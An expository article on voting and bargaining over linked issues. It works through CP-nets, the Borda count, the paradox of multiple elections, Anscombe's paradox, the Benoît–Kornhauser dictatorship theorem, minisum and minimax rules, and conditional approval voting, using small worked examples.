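# Voting and bargaining over linked issues: how preference aggregation in combinatorial domains differs from negotiation

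## Group decisions over several linked issues

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences into one decision for all of them, most famously through voting rules. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties with different interests reach an agreement that each of them accepts. Both apply when a group has to settle several questions at once and the answer to one affects the answer to another. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, describe friends choosing a common menu. Some want white wine if the main course is fish and red wine otherwise, so they cannot sensibly choose the wine before the food. Members of an association electing a president and a treasurer face the same difficulty if they don't want the two to be close friends.

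An *issue* is a question the group has to settle, and it has a finite list of possible values. An *outcome*, or package, fixes one value for every issue. If the issues are the main course and the wine, "fish with white wine" is an outcome, but "fish" alone is not. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) defines issues and outcomes the same way. The *combinatorial domain* is the set of all possible outcomes.

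The number of possible outcomes is the product of the numbers of values the issues can take, so it grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten yes/no issues give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) cites the Californians who voted on eleven propositions on the day of the 2012 presidential election, in effect choosing among 2,048 packages. The number of possible rankings grows faster still. Six yes/no issues give only 64 outcomes, but these can be ranked in 64! ≈ 1.27 × 10⁸⁹ ways, a figure that *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024) uses to show why full rankings are practical only in very small domains. The figure perhaps overstates the difficulty, since a voter only has to sort the 64 outcomes, which is tedious but possible. With ten issues she would have to sort 1,024, and with twenty more than a million.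 Separate votes on each issue avoid the sorting, but they can produce very bad results when the issues depend on each other.

### Two people, a venue and a month

Ana and Ben are planning an event together. They have to choose a venue (X, Y or Z) and a month (1, 2 or 3), which makes two issues with three values each and nine outcomes. Y3 stands for venue Y in month 3. Their preferences, best first, are:

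- Ana: Y3, Y2, Y1, X2, X3, X1, Z1, Z2, Z3
- Ben: X1, Z1, Y1, X2, Z2, Y2, X3, Z3, Y3

Ana cares most about the venue. She prefers Y in any month to X in any month, and X in any month to Z in any month. Her favorite month depends on the venue: the latest for Y, the middle one for X, and the earliest for Z. Ben cares most about the month and prefers earlier ones. Within any month, he prefers X to Z and Z to Y.

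Both lists are *rankings*, which give only an order. A *numerical utility* would also express how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Utilities of 100, 95 and 20 for Y3, Y2 and Y1 fit Ana's ranking, and so do 100, 30 and 25, but she would hardly mind a move from month 3 to month 2 under the first set and would mind it a great deal under the second. Most voting rules use rankings and much of bargaining theory uses utilities, though neither field has to. Anyone who adds Ana's utilities to Ben's also assumes that a point of hers is worth the same as a point of his, and nothing in the two lists supports that.

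Ben's preferences are *separable*, meaning that what he wants on one issue never depends on the other. Formally, a person's preferences are separable if, for any two values *a* and *b* of an issue and any two ways *r* and *s* of filling in the remaining issues, she prefers (*a*, *r*) to (*b*, *r*) exactly when she prefers (*a*, *s*) to (*b*, *s*). Ana's preferences are not separable, because she prefers month 3 to month 2 at Y but month 2 to month 3 at X. Her preferences over months are *conditional* on the venue. Chevaleyre and colleagues regard separability as a very demanding assumption that real voters are unlikely to meet. For example, in a referendum on spending, a voter with a limit on the taxes she will pay may support one project only if another fails.

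A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) is a compact way to record such dependencies. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines one as a graph whose nodes are the issues, with a table at each node. An arrow from venue to month means that the venue affects which month the person prefers, so the table for month needs one ranking of the months for each venue. Ana's CP-net has only this arrow, and her two tables have four lines in total.

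| Issue | If the venue is | Ana's ranking of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | (no condition) | Y, X, Z |
| Month | Y | 3, 2, 1 |
| Month | X | 2, 3, 1 |
| Month | Z | 1, 2, 3 |

Each line states a preference "all else being equal". The top line therefore implies that Ana prefers Y3 to X3 and X1 to Z1, since the month is the same in each pair. Chaining the lines gives further preferences. Ana prefers X1 to Z1 for the venue and X2 to X1 for the month, so she prefers X2 to Z1. But no chain connects Y1 with X2 or X3, which differ from it on both issues, so the CP-net is compatible with three rankings. Y1 can rank above X2 and X3, between them, or below both.

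Gaps of this kind are common but not inevitable. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These preferences rank all four dinners. Ana's case has a gap because we don't know the relative importance of the issues. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) uses lexicographic preference trees, which combine conditional tables with an order of importance among the issues and always yield one complete ranking. Once we know that venue matters more to Ana than month, Y1 goes above X2 and X3, and the resulting ranking matches the list given for her.

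With nine outcomes the CP-net saves little effort, but for ten yes/no issues, each depending on at most one other and with no circular dependencies, it needs at most nineteen lines to cover 1,024 outcomes. The best outcome is also easy to find by going through the issues in the order of the arrows and picking the best value each time, which for Ana means Y and then month 3. The saving shrinks as dependencies multiply, and an issue that depends on all nine others needs 512 lines for that issue alone. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* uses a simpler format, conditional ballots, in which a voter marks the values of an issue she approves of, given the issues on which it depends, and does not rank them.

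### From a profile to a winner

A *profile* is the list of all participants' preferences. A *voting rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a winning outcome. One example is the Borda count, which dates from the eighteenth century. With nine outcomes, each voter gives 8 points to her top-ranked outcome, 7 to the next, and so on down to 0, and the outcome with the highest total wins.

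| Outcome | Points from Ana | Points from Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| X1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Y2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| X2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Z1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Y3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| X3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Z2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Z3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Y1 wins with 12 points, one ahead of X1, although it is third on both lists. Its win depends on comparisons that Ana's CP-net leaves open. If she had ranked Y1 below X2 and X3, her CP-net would be the same, but Y1 would have 10 points and X1 and X2 would tie for the win with 11. A group that collects CP-nets to save effort therefore cannot rely on them alone to compute the Borda count. The points also do not measure how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, because the method uses equal steps from 8 down to 0 regardless of how much more Ana likes one option than the next.

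An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. X2 is Pareto-dominated because Ana and Ben both prefer Y1, and Z1 is Pareto-dominated because both prefer X1. Only Y3, Y2, Y1 and X1 are not Pareto-dominated, so moving from any of these four to any other outcome makes at least one of the two worse off. The Borda count never elects a Pareto-dominated outcome, because the outcome that dominates it would have more points.

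A *Condorcet winner* is an outcome that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Brandt and colleagues' handbook has a profile of 303 voters in which 102 rank three candidates a, b, c from best to worst, 101 rank them b, c, a, and 100 rank them c, b, a. Here b is the Condorcet winner, by 201 votes to 102 against a and by 203 to 100 against c, although a has the most first places. Other profiles have no Condorcet winner because majority preferences can form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. Ana and Ben have no Condorcet winner either, because a majority of two people is both of them and no outcome is at the top of both their lists.

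### Offers, refusals and the fallback

A *negotiation protocol* is a set of rules that determine who may propose what and when, and what counts as agreement. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, treats a protocol as a definition of the acceptable moves. He has in mind parties who open with proposals that suit themselves and then revise them step by step. In the alternating-offers protocol, Ana proposes a package, say Y3. If Ben accepts, they carry it out. If he rejects it, he proposes a package, say X1, which Ana may accept or reject in turn. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) point out that these rules do not guarantee an agreement, since the two could keep rejecting each other's offers.

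For that reason, a description of a negotiation must include a *disagreement outcome*, which is what happens if the parties do not agree. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, calls it the conflict deal. He sets its utility at zero for both sides and admits only agreements with non-negative utility, so that neither side does worse by agreeing than by walking away. For Ana and Ben, the disagreement outcome might be that there is no event. The Borda count did not use where either of them would rank "no event" among the nine packages, but in a negotiation that ranking limits which packages each will accept. If Ben would rather have no event than hold it in month 3, for example, Ana can stop proposing Y3.

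In bargaining theory, a *bargaining solution* is a function that takes the parties' preferences and a disagreement outcome and returns an agreement, without describing any offers. It looks much like a voting rule with the disagreement outcome as an additional input.

### Three questions about the contrast

In *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012) distinguish negotiating a package from choosing one by vote. They describe voting theory as using a given rule to determine one, some or all optimal outcomes from a given collection of preferences. In most real-life negotiations, the parties do not fully know what the others want, and they often miss packages that would have been better for all of them. Their example is a research group that has to agree on a standard computer, where the operating system a member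 prefers may depend on the processor. They propose a protocol for people who would rather not disclose their preferences, and say it differs from voting in its incomplete information and the "distributed manner" in which it runs. In voting as Brandt and colleagues describe it, voters report to a central authority that gathers the votes and computes the outcome.

This statement of the contrast is useful, but it does not quite separate voting from negotiation. Li and colleagues also mention negotiators who know each other's preferences and reach an efficient agreement through successive concessions, and they treat voting theory as the study of similar situations with complete information. They mainly distinguish between known and unknown preferences, and negotiation occurs in both cases.

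Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) had drawn a bolder conclusion two decades earlier, in work on software agents that have to coordinate. They reasoned that once everybody's preferences and a standard of optimality are known, the best option can be computed directly. The substantive role of negotiation must then be to reveal preferences, and agents with another way of revealing them would have less need to negotiate. Their argument, as they note in a footnote, requires preferences to stay fixed during the negotiation. If Ben tells Ana something about venue Z that changes her mind, a count based on her old ranking would not reflect the change.

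A larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't allow for refusal. Suppose Ana and Ben fully disclose their rankings, and the Borda count selects Y1. Ben may still hold out for X1, and whether that is wise depends on what each of them would lose without a deal.

It seems better, then, to split the contrast into separate questions: who knows the preferences, and who runs the procedure. A voting rule is defined on a complete preference profile, but somebody has to collect that profile, and voters can withhold or misstate their preferences just as negotiators can. An election normally has someone who counts the votes, while two people exchanging offers need nobody else. The answers to the two questions are independent. Ana and Ben could show each other their rankings and add up the Borda points themselves, with full information and no authority. Or each could confide in a mediator, who would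 know both rankings but could only suggest Y1, while Ana and Ben would not know each other's rankings.

Voting and bargaining also differ in what happens when the parties don't agree. A voting rule, as Brandt and colleagues define it, returns at least one winner for every profile, though ties may need to be broken. A group can put "do nothing" on the ballot, as in a referendum on a new swimming pool, but that option can lose like any other. When agreement has to be unanimous, any party can bring about the disagreement outcome by saying no.

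## Voting on each issue separately

In most referendums, voters mark yes or no on every question, and officials count each question separately. A question passes if it has more yes votes than no votes. When an issue has more than two options, voters pick or rank them, and a rule such as plurality (the option with the most first places wins) determines the winner. The outcome combines the winning options from all the issues.

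Voting on each issue separately takes little effort. With twenty yes/no issues, a voter makes twenty marks instead of ranking every package, and the count is simple addition. But Lang and Xia (2016) point out in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, a chapter of Brandt and colleagues' handbook, that the method treats all preferences as separable. It also discards information about which issues matter most to each voter, which causes problems even when preferences are separable.

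### A winning package that nobody voted for

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that the winning package can be the one with the fewest votes. One of their examples has 13 voters and three issues. In the yes/no version that Endriss uses, with Y for yes and N for no, the ballots are:

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| YNN | 3 |
| NYN | 3 |
| NNY | 3 |
| YYN | 1 |
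| YNY | 1 |
| NYY | 1 |
| YYY | 1 |
| NNN | 0 |

Suppose 13 people vote yes (Y) or no (N) on three issues. The packages YNN, NYN and NNY get three votes each, and YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY get one each. Each issue is rejected by 7 to 6, so the outcome is NNN, the only package with no votes. Three voters are enough if other packages may also have no votes. With ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, yes wins each issue by 2 to 1 and the outcome is YYY. With four issues, the outcome can be the exact opposite of the most popular package. Suppose YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY get two votes each and NNNN gets three. Yes wins each issue by 6 to 5, so the outcome is YYYY, which has no votes. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) adds that all the packages sufficiently close to the winner can also have no votes.

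NNN may not be a bad choice for the 13 voters. Nine of them agree with it on two of the three issues, and it may well be their second choice. Brams and colleagues show that issue-by-issue majority works like a special Borda count. Each ballot gives a package one point for every issue on which they agree and subtracts one for every issue on which they differ, and the package with the highest total wins. NNN gets 3 points and YNN gets 1. The method is therefore reasonable if every voter cares equally about every issue, but the ballots don't record whether they do.

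Brams and colleagues also examined images of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when California voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Eleven propositions passed in the county, and nobody had voted for the winning combination. This is weak evidence of a problem, because 28 yes/no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and with 1.8 million ballots more than 99% of them had to get no votes. The two most common ballots were those left blank on all 28 propositions (1.75%) and those marked no on all 28 (1.72%).

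The vote on three environmental bond measures on the same ballot is more telling. The county's voters approved the first and third but rejected the second (YNY). Fewer than 6% had voted that way, which put YNY fifth among the eight packages. About half the voters wanted all of the bonds (26%) or none (25%), and they got a mixture. We can't tell from this how unhappy they were, since a YYY voter did get two of the three bonds. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* tested two other ways of counting the county's ballots, and both would have changed the outcome. One counts a ballot with blanks as a vote for every package it is compatible with, and the other splits a single vote among those packages.

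Legislatures can produce the same pattern. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), though only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% supported only NAFTA and 32% only the budget.

### When the issues depend on each other

The harm is easier to judge if we know how the voters rank every package. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, study voters whose preferences are not separable. Lang and Xia reproduce an example of theirs with three voters and three issues, here with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

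| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011, 001, 100, 010, 000, 111 |
| 2 | 101, 011, 110, 010, 100, 001, 000, 111 |
| 3 | 011, 110, 101, 100, 010, 001, 000, 111 |

If each voter votes on each issue according to her favorite package, every issue passes by 2 to 1 and the outcome is 111. All three voters rank 111 last, so they would all have preferred any of the other seven packages. Such rankings would make sense if the issues were three public projects and a town could afford only two.

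These are the same three ballots as YYN, YNY and NYY above. Voters who care equally about every issue would cast them too, and 111 would be a good compromise for those voters, but no way of counting the ballots can distinguish the two situations.

The example assumes that people vote for the values in their favorite package. It is not clear that they should. Lang and Xia discuss a town that votes on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Let the town have 101 voters:

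- 50 voters: pool only, tennis court only, neither, both
- 50 voters: tennis court only, pool only, neither, both
- 1 voter: both, tennis court only, pool only, neither

Take a voter in the first group, and suppose that her vote decides whether the town builds the pool.

| If the tennis court | A yes on the pool gives | A no on the pool gives |
|---|---|---|
| passes | both (her worst) | tennis court only (her second) |
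| fails | pool only (her best) | neither (her third) |

She should vote yes if the tennis court will fail and no if it will pass. But the two votes are simultaneous, and she cannot write "only if there is no tennis court" on the ballot. Lacy and Niou assume that voters like her are optimistic and vote as if the other issue will be decided the way they want. Both projects then pass by 51 to 50, and the town gets the package that 100 of its 101 voters rank last. The tennis court alone was the Condorcet winner. It would have beaten the pool alone by 51 to 50, both projects by 100 to 1, and neither by 101 to 0.

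Assuming that voters are optimistic is convenient, but some might reason differently. According to Lang and Xia, severe failures can occur even if all voters know each other's preferences and vote strategically. Lacy and Niou find, however, that either voting on the issues in sequence or trading votes prevents the choice of a package that would lose to every other package in a pairwise vote.

### When every voter's preferences are separable

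A voter who wants the pool whether or not there is a tennis court can vote yes on the pool without regretting it afterwards. If all voters have separable preferences like hers, the issues are yes/no questions and the number of voters is odd, issue-by-issue majority elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner is a package that beats every other in a pairwise vote. Lang and Xia credit this result about issue-by-issue majority to Kadane (1972). If a package had the minority's value on some issue, the majority on that issue would prefer a package that differed only by having their value there, because their preferences are separable. The original package would then lose a pairwise vote, so it could not be a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner must therefore have the majority's value on every issue.

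With three or more values per issue, the guarantee depends on the rule used for each issue, and plurality does not provide it. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) gives an example of an election for two posts, with three candidates each, where all voters have separable preferences. Plurality elects a pair that every voter ranks seventh out of nine, even though another pair is a Condorcet winner.

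Few of the possible rankings are separable. With three yes/no issues, for example, only 384 of the 40,320 ways to rank the eight packages are separable. Real voters do not pick their rankings at random, though, so the share of separable rankings in an actual electorate could be much higher.

Even with separable preferences, the outcome can be Pareto-dominated. Lang and Xia illustrate this with an example by Özkal-Sanver and Sanver:

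| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111, 011, 101, 001, 110, 010, 100, 000 |
| 2 | 100, 000, 101, 001, 110, 010, 111, 011 |
| 3 | 010, 011, 000, 001, 110, 111, 100, 101 |

Suppose three voters decide three yes-or-no issues by a separate majority vote on each. Voter 1 wants yes on every issue, voter 2 wants yes only on the first, and voter 3 wants yes only on the second. The majorities are yes, yes and no, so the outcome is 110, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. But all three voters rank 001 fourth and 110 fifth, so they would all prefer 001 to the outcome that won.

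Under 110, each voter wins two issues and loses the one she cares about most, which is issue 3 for voter 1, issue 2 for voter 2 and issue 1 for voter 3. Moving to 001 reverses all three decisions, so each voter loses the two issues that matter less to her and wins the one that matters most. The example is consistent with Kadane's result, which implies that only 110 could have been a Condorcet winner. Since 110 loses to 001 by 3 to 0, there is no Condorcet winner.

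*Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) identifies exactly when Pareto failure is possible on yes/no issues under rules that use only the voters' favorite packages. If the winner is always some voter's favorite, the failure cannot happen, since that voter would be worse off with any other package. When the winner is nobody's favorite, which is the paradox described by Brams and colleagues, every voter has lost on at least one issue. If each voter cares enough about an issue she lost, they all prefer the opposite package.

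Ordinary election statistics don't show whether all the voters would prefer a different combination of winners. In Benoît and Kornhauser's example of an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief, each winner receives two thirds of the votes and each voter gets two of her three choices, but all the voters may still prefer the three losing candidates as a group.

### Why only a dictatorship is always efficient

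One might hope to avoid the problem by replacing majority rule with something cleverer. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that this is impossible as long as the issues remain separate. Their theorem covers every rule that decides each issue using only the voters' rankings of that issue's values. The rule may differ from one issue to the next, and it may give some voters more weight than others. Voters have separable preferences without ties and report them truthfully. There is at least one voter, and each issue has at least two values. Suppose also that there are

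- at least three issues, or
- at least two issues, one of which has at least three values.

Then the only rule that never selects a Pareto-dominated package is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets her favorite value on every issue.

The theorem doesn't cover the case of two yes/no issues, where majority rule works if the number of voters is odd. More than half the voters are on the winning side of each issue, so at least one voter wins on both and gets her favorite package. With three issues, the majorities may have no voter in common, as the last example showed.

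Benoît and Kornhauser's argument is short when there are only two voters, Ana and Ben, who for now can have any separable preferences. Suppose some venue ballots lead to a venue other than Ana's favorite, and some month ballots lead to a month other than Ben's favorite. These ballots can occur together because each issue is counted separately. If Ana cares mainly about the venue and Ben mainly about the month, both would then prefer her favorite venue in his favorite month to this outcome.

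Suppose instead that Ana always gets her way on the venue but not on the month. Then her favorite month can lose when she and Ben disagree on the venue. If she cares mainly about the month and he cares mainly about the venue, both would prefer his venue in her month to the result. The same reasoning works with the names exchanged. The only remaining possibility is that one person decides both issues, which is trivially efficient because any change would make the dictator worse off.

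Ana and Ben from the running example face the first problem. Ana votes for venue Y and month 3, Ben votes for venue X and month 1, and both issues are tied. If Ben wins ties on the venue and Ana wins ties on the month, they get X3, although both prefer Y1.

The theorem is a more direct worry in practice for a small group, such as a committee of five, than for a large electorate. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that with thousands or millions of voters, almost every package will be somebody's favorite, so a package is unlikely to win if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. They take little comfort from this, since it gives no reason to think that the winner is any good.

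Stronger assumptions about preferences can also rule out Pareto failure. In one case that Benoît and Kornhauser mention, voters all rank the posts in the same order of importance, for example mayor, then district attorney, then police chief, and each cares more about getting her favorite in one post than about all the less important posts combined. Plurality is then efficient, because the winning mayor's supporters would reject any package with a different mayor, the winning district attorney's supporters would then reject any change to the second post, and so on. According to Lang and Xia, it is also sufficient that each voter always prefers whichever package matches her favorite on more issues. Both assumptions are strict, and they exclude the mix of priorities that made everyone prefer 001 to 110.

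### Anscombe's paradox

When voters count every issue equally, voting on each issue separately cannot cause a Pareto failure, but most voters can still dislike the outcome. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three issues. One votes YNN, one NYN, one NNY, and two YYY. Yes wins every issue by 3 to 2, but the first three voters each agree with YYY on only one issue, so NNN would beat YYY by 3 to 2 in a direct vote.

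Wagner showed in 1983 that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least 75% across the issues, a result known as the rule of three-fourths. For the paradox to occur, more voters must disagree with the outcome on most issues than agree with it on most issues. Even if those who agree on most issues agree on all of them, the majorities then average less than 75%. In the five-voter example, the majorities are only 60%.

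Baharav and colleagues extend this rule to issues of unequal importance, using weights that either all voters share or each voter chooses for herself. In both cases, a weighted average majority of at least three quarters rules out the paradox. With shared weights, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and matches the issue-by-issue majority on more than half the total weight. But with individual weights, every package with that much support may be far from the majority's choices.

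A small case modeled on theirs shows how. Nine voters want yes on issue 1 and give it 90% of their weight. Ten voters want no on issue 1 and give it 70% of theirs. Everyone wants yes on issue 2. The weighted vote on issue 1 is 8.1 for yes and 7 for no, so the weighted majority outcome is yes on both issues. But every voter puts more than half her weight on issue 1, so she supports exactly those packages that match her view on it. Any package with yes on issue 1 therefore loses by 10 to 9. A package can win majority support only by going against the weighted majority on issue 1, which has nearly 80% of the total weight.

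It is also hard to check in advance whether a Condorcet winner exists. Baharav and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-hard, even with equal weights and an odd number of voters, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Only the issue-by-issue winner has to be checked, but a large number of packages might beat it. Baharav and colleagues see an advantage in this, because opponents of the outcome will also have a hard time finding a package that defeats it.

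### Missed exchanges

When Ana and Ben end up with X3, Ben has his venue and Ana has her month, but each cares more about the other issue. Ben can give up the venue in return for Ana giving up the month, which gets them Y1. The move from 110 to 001 is the same kind of trade among three people. Everyone gains from both trades, so the parties could agree to them unanimously if they knew about them.

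In other failures, only some voters would agree to change the outcome. In the town with the pool and the tennis court, 100 of 101 voters would prefer to give up one of the projects, but the last voter would refuse because she already has her favorite outcome. In Anscombe's paradox, two of the five voters would refuse to replace YYY with NNN. A majority vote between packages could override these voters, but a negotiation that requires everyone's consent could not.

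Bargaining over several issues separately may also be inefficient, according to work by Inderst that Benoît and Kornhauser cite. To find the exchange that leads to Y1, Ana and Ben have to discuss the venue and the month together.

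## Voting on whole packages and voting in sequence

Separate votes go wrong because voters cannot compare whole packages. One remedy is to vote on packages, either directly or through a shorter ballot from which the counting rule derives preferences over packages. Another is to vote on the issues one at a time, so that voters know the earlier results when they reach the later issues.

### One vote for a favorite package

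In plurality voting on packages, each voter names her favorite package and the one with the most votes wins. The ballot is short, and the winner is always some voter's favorite, so it cannot be Pareto-dominated. With many packages, though, the votes scatter. Endriss considers 20 voters and ten yes/no issues, which make 1,024 packages, and puts the chance that no package gets more than one vote at about 83%. A tie-breaking rule would then decide among 20 packages with one vote each.

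The 83% figure holds if voters pick packages at random. The second voter picks a different package from the first with probability 1023/1024, the third differs from both with probability 1022/1024, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities for all 20 voters gives about 0.83. Real voters tend to cluster, like the half of Los Angeles County voters who wanted all three environmental bonds or none. Clustering makes a complete tie less likely, but a package could still win with three votes out of 20, and the ballots would not show whether the other 17 voters find it acceptable or terrible. If Ana and Ben each vote for one package, Y3 and X1 get one vote each and Y1 gets none.

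Brandt and colleagues' handbook recommends full rankings for up to four or five yes/no issues (16 or 32 packages) and considers them hopeless beyond a few dozen packages. A shortlist keeps the rankings manageable but gives a lot of power to whoever draws it up. In the town with the pool and the tennis court, a chair who wants the pool could leave "tennis court only" off the list. "Pool only" would then beat both remaining packages.

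### Distance from a favorite

If we assume that voters like packages close to their favorite, a counting rule can use more of the information in the same short ballot. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of issues on which two packages differ. The *minisum* rule picks the package with the smallest total distance to all the ballots, and the *minimax* rule picks the one whose largest distance to any ballot is smallest.

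If every package is allowed, minisum gives the same result as a separate majority vote on each yes/no issue, but the two can differ when there are constraints. In an example from the handbook, four voters elect a committee of two from four candidates. Their ballots are 1110, 1101, 1010 and 1010, where 1 marks a candidate the voter approves of.

| Committee | Distances to the four ballots | Total | Largest |
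|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1100 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

Minisum elects 1010, the exact choice of two voters. Minimax elects 1100, because 1010 leaves the second voter at distance 3.

Minimax can give one person a great deal of influence. In the example of the 13 voters whose separate votes produced NNN, every package except YYY is the exact opposite of somebody's ballot. Minimax therefore elects YYY, although nine of the voters agree with it on only one issue. The one voter who wanted YYY alone rules out NNN. The handbook therefore describes minimax as sensible for small groups and much less so for large electorates. Finding the minimax committee is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, but some fast methods keep the largest distance to at most twice the minimum possible.

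Both rules assume that only a package's distance from each voter's favorite matters, which fails when issues depend on each other. In the town, building both projects is at distance 1 from the ballots of 100 voters and at distance 0 from the last one, for a total of 100. Either project alone has a total of 101 and a largest distance of 2. Minisum and minimax therefore select building both, which 100 of the 101 voters rank last. Limiting the choice to packages that somebody voted for would not help, since the last voter voted for both projects.

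### Voting through CP-nets

CP-nets can record such dependencies. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004), in *mCP nets*, proposed collecting one from each voter and using the nets to compare packages two at a time. One package beats another if it ranks higher in every net or, in a weaker version, in a majority of them.

However, because the CP-nets leave some comparisons open, a count based on them treats X2 as Pareto-optimal, although Ana and Ben both prefer Y1. Neither net ranks Y1 against X2. In Ben's net, this is because Y1 has the better month for him but the worse venue. No other package ranks above X2 in both nets. The count does show that both prefer X1 to Z1, which differ only in the venue.

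Rossi and colleagues argued that some package is always unbeaten under the majority version, because two packages cannot both beat each other. This does not follow, since three packages can still form a cycle. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, show that even finding out whether an unbeaten package exists is very hard. Their results cover yes/no issues and nets without circular dependencies:

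| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a majority of the nets rank package *a* above package *b*? | NP-complete |
| Is package *a* unbeaten by any majority? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an unbeaten package? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last entry is a class of problems that would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Unanimity is easier in one respect, because any voter's favorite package is Pareto-optimal and is easy to find if the voter's CP-net has no cycles. Even without disagreement among voters, checking whether a package wins can be hard because there are so many packages to search. Endriss describes ballots on which each voter states one logical condition that the package should meet. Checking whether a given package wins is then co-NP-complete, even with just one voter.

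A group can avoid some of this by merging the CP-nets into one. For each issue, and for each way of settling the others, the merged net records what the majority wants. The handbook gives an example with three voters and two issues, which can be read as a pool and a tennis court:

- Voter 1 does not want a pool. She wants a tennis court if there is no pool, and no court if there is one.
- Voter 2 does not want a tennis court. She wants a pool if there is no court, and no pool if there is one.
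- Voter 3 wants each project whatever happens to the other.

Voters 2 and 3 want the pool if there is no court, but voters 1 and 2 don't want it if there is one. Voters 1 and 3 want the court if there is no pool, but voters 1 and 2 don't want it if there is one. The merged net therefore favors building exactly one project but does not determine which. "Pool only" and "court only" each beat the two packages that differ from them on one issue. Voter 1 prefers "court only" and voter 2 prefers "pool only", so voter 3 would decide between them, but voter 3's CP-net does not rank the two.

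Some authors call a package that beats all its neighbors a local Condorcet winner. A true Condorcet winner is always a local one, but a profile can have several local winners or none. In the town of 101 voters, the pool alone is also a local winner, although it loses to the tennis court alone. Li and Vo write in *Choosing Combinatorial Social Choice by Heuristic Search* that true Condorcet winners almost never exist in practice when packages far outnumber voters, so a group may have to accept a weaker criterion.

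The merged net can also be much larger than the voters' own nets. Suppose eleven voters each let their wishes on one issue depend on a different one of eleven other issues. Their tables for that issue have 22 lines in total. The majority's wish depends on all eleven other issues, so the merged table needs 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines. In *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024) look for a merged net that disagrees as little as possible with the voters' nets about pairs of neighbors. They show that, for a fixed number of voters, the best net can be computed in linear time, however many issues there are. For larger groups, adopting the best of the voters' own nets produces at most twice the minimum disagreement. Their improved method never does worse than this, and in one family of cases it finds the optimum while the simpler method's disagreement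 approaches twice the minimum.

Li and Vo search through partial packages instead of building a merged net. In one of their examples, three voters rank the eight packages for three yes/no issues, and the aim is to find a package whose lowest rank on any voter's list is as high as possible. If the first issue is yes, one voter can get no better than her fifth choice. If it is no, every voter might still get her first or second choice, so the search continues there and leaves the other branch for later. Two steps later, it reaches a package that no voter ranks below fourth, and it can stop because no unexplored branch can beat fourth place. With numerical scores like these, the method always finds a best package. For rules based on majority comparisons, Li and Vo claim only that it finds packages close to the winners.

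### Conditional approval ballots

Conditional approval ballots can also record dependencies between issues. An outcome dissatisfies a voter on an issue if she does not approve the value chosen for it, given the values chosen for the other issues. The conditional minisum rule, which Barrot and Lang introduced in 2016, elects the outcome with the fewest dissatisfactions across all voters and issues.

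*On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control* (Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2022) illustrates the rule with three co-authors who must decide whether to do more work before a deadline, whether to split the results into several papers, and whether to invite another co-author.

- Author 1 wants more work. She wants to split the results if they do more work and to keep them together otherwise. She wants the new co-author only if they don't split.
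- Author 2 does not want more work and has no view on splitting. She wants the new co-author only if they do more work and write a single paper.
- Author 3 wants more work and a split. She has no view on the new co-author unless they do neither of these, in which case she is against the invitation.

The table counts each author's dissatisfactions. The letters give the decisions on work, splitting and the invitation, in that order.

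| Outcome | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYN | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| YYY | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| YNY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| NYN | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| NNN | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| YNN | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| NYY | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| NNY | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

They do more work, split the results and invite nobody, and only author 2 is dissatisfied, on one issue.

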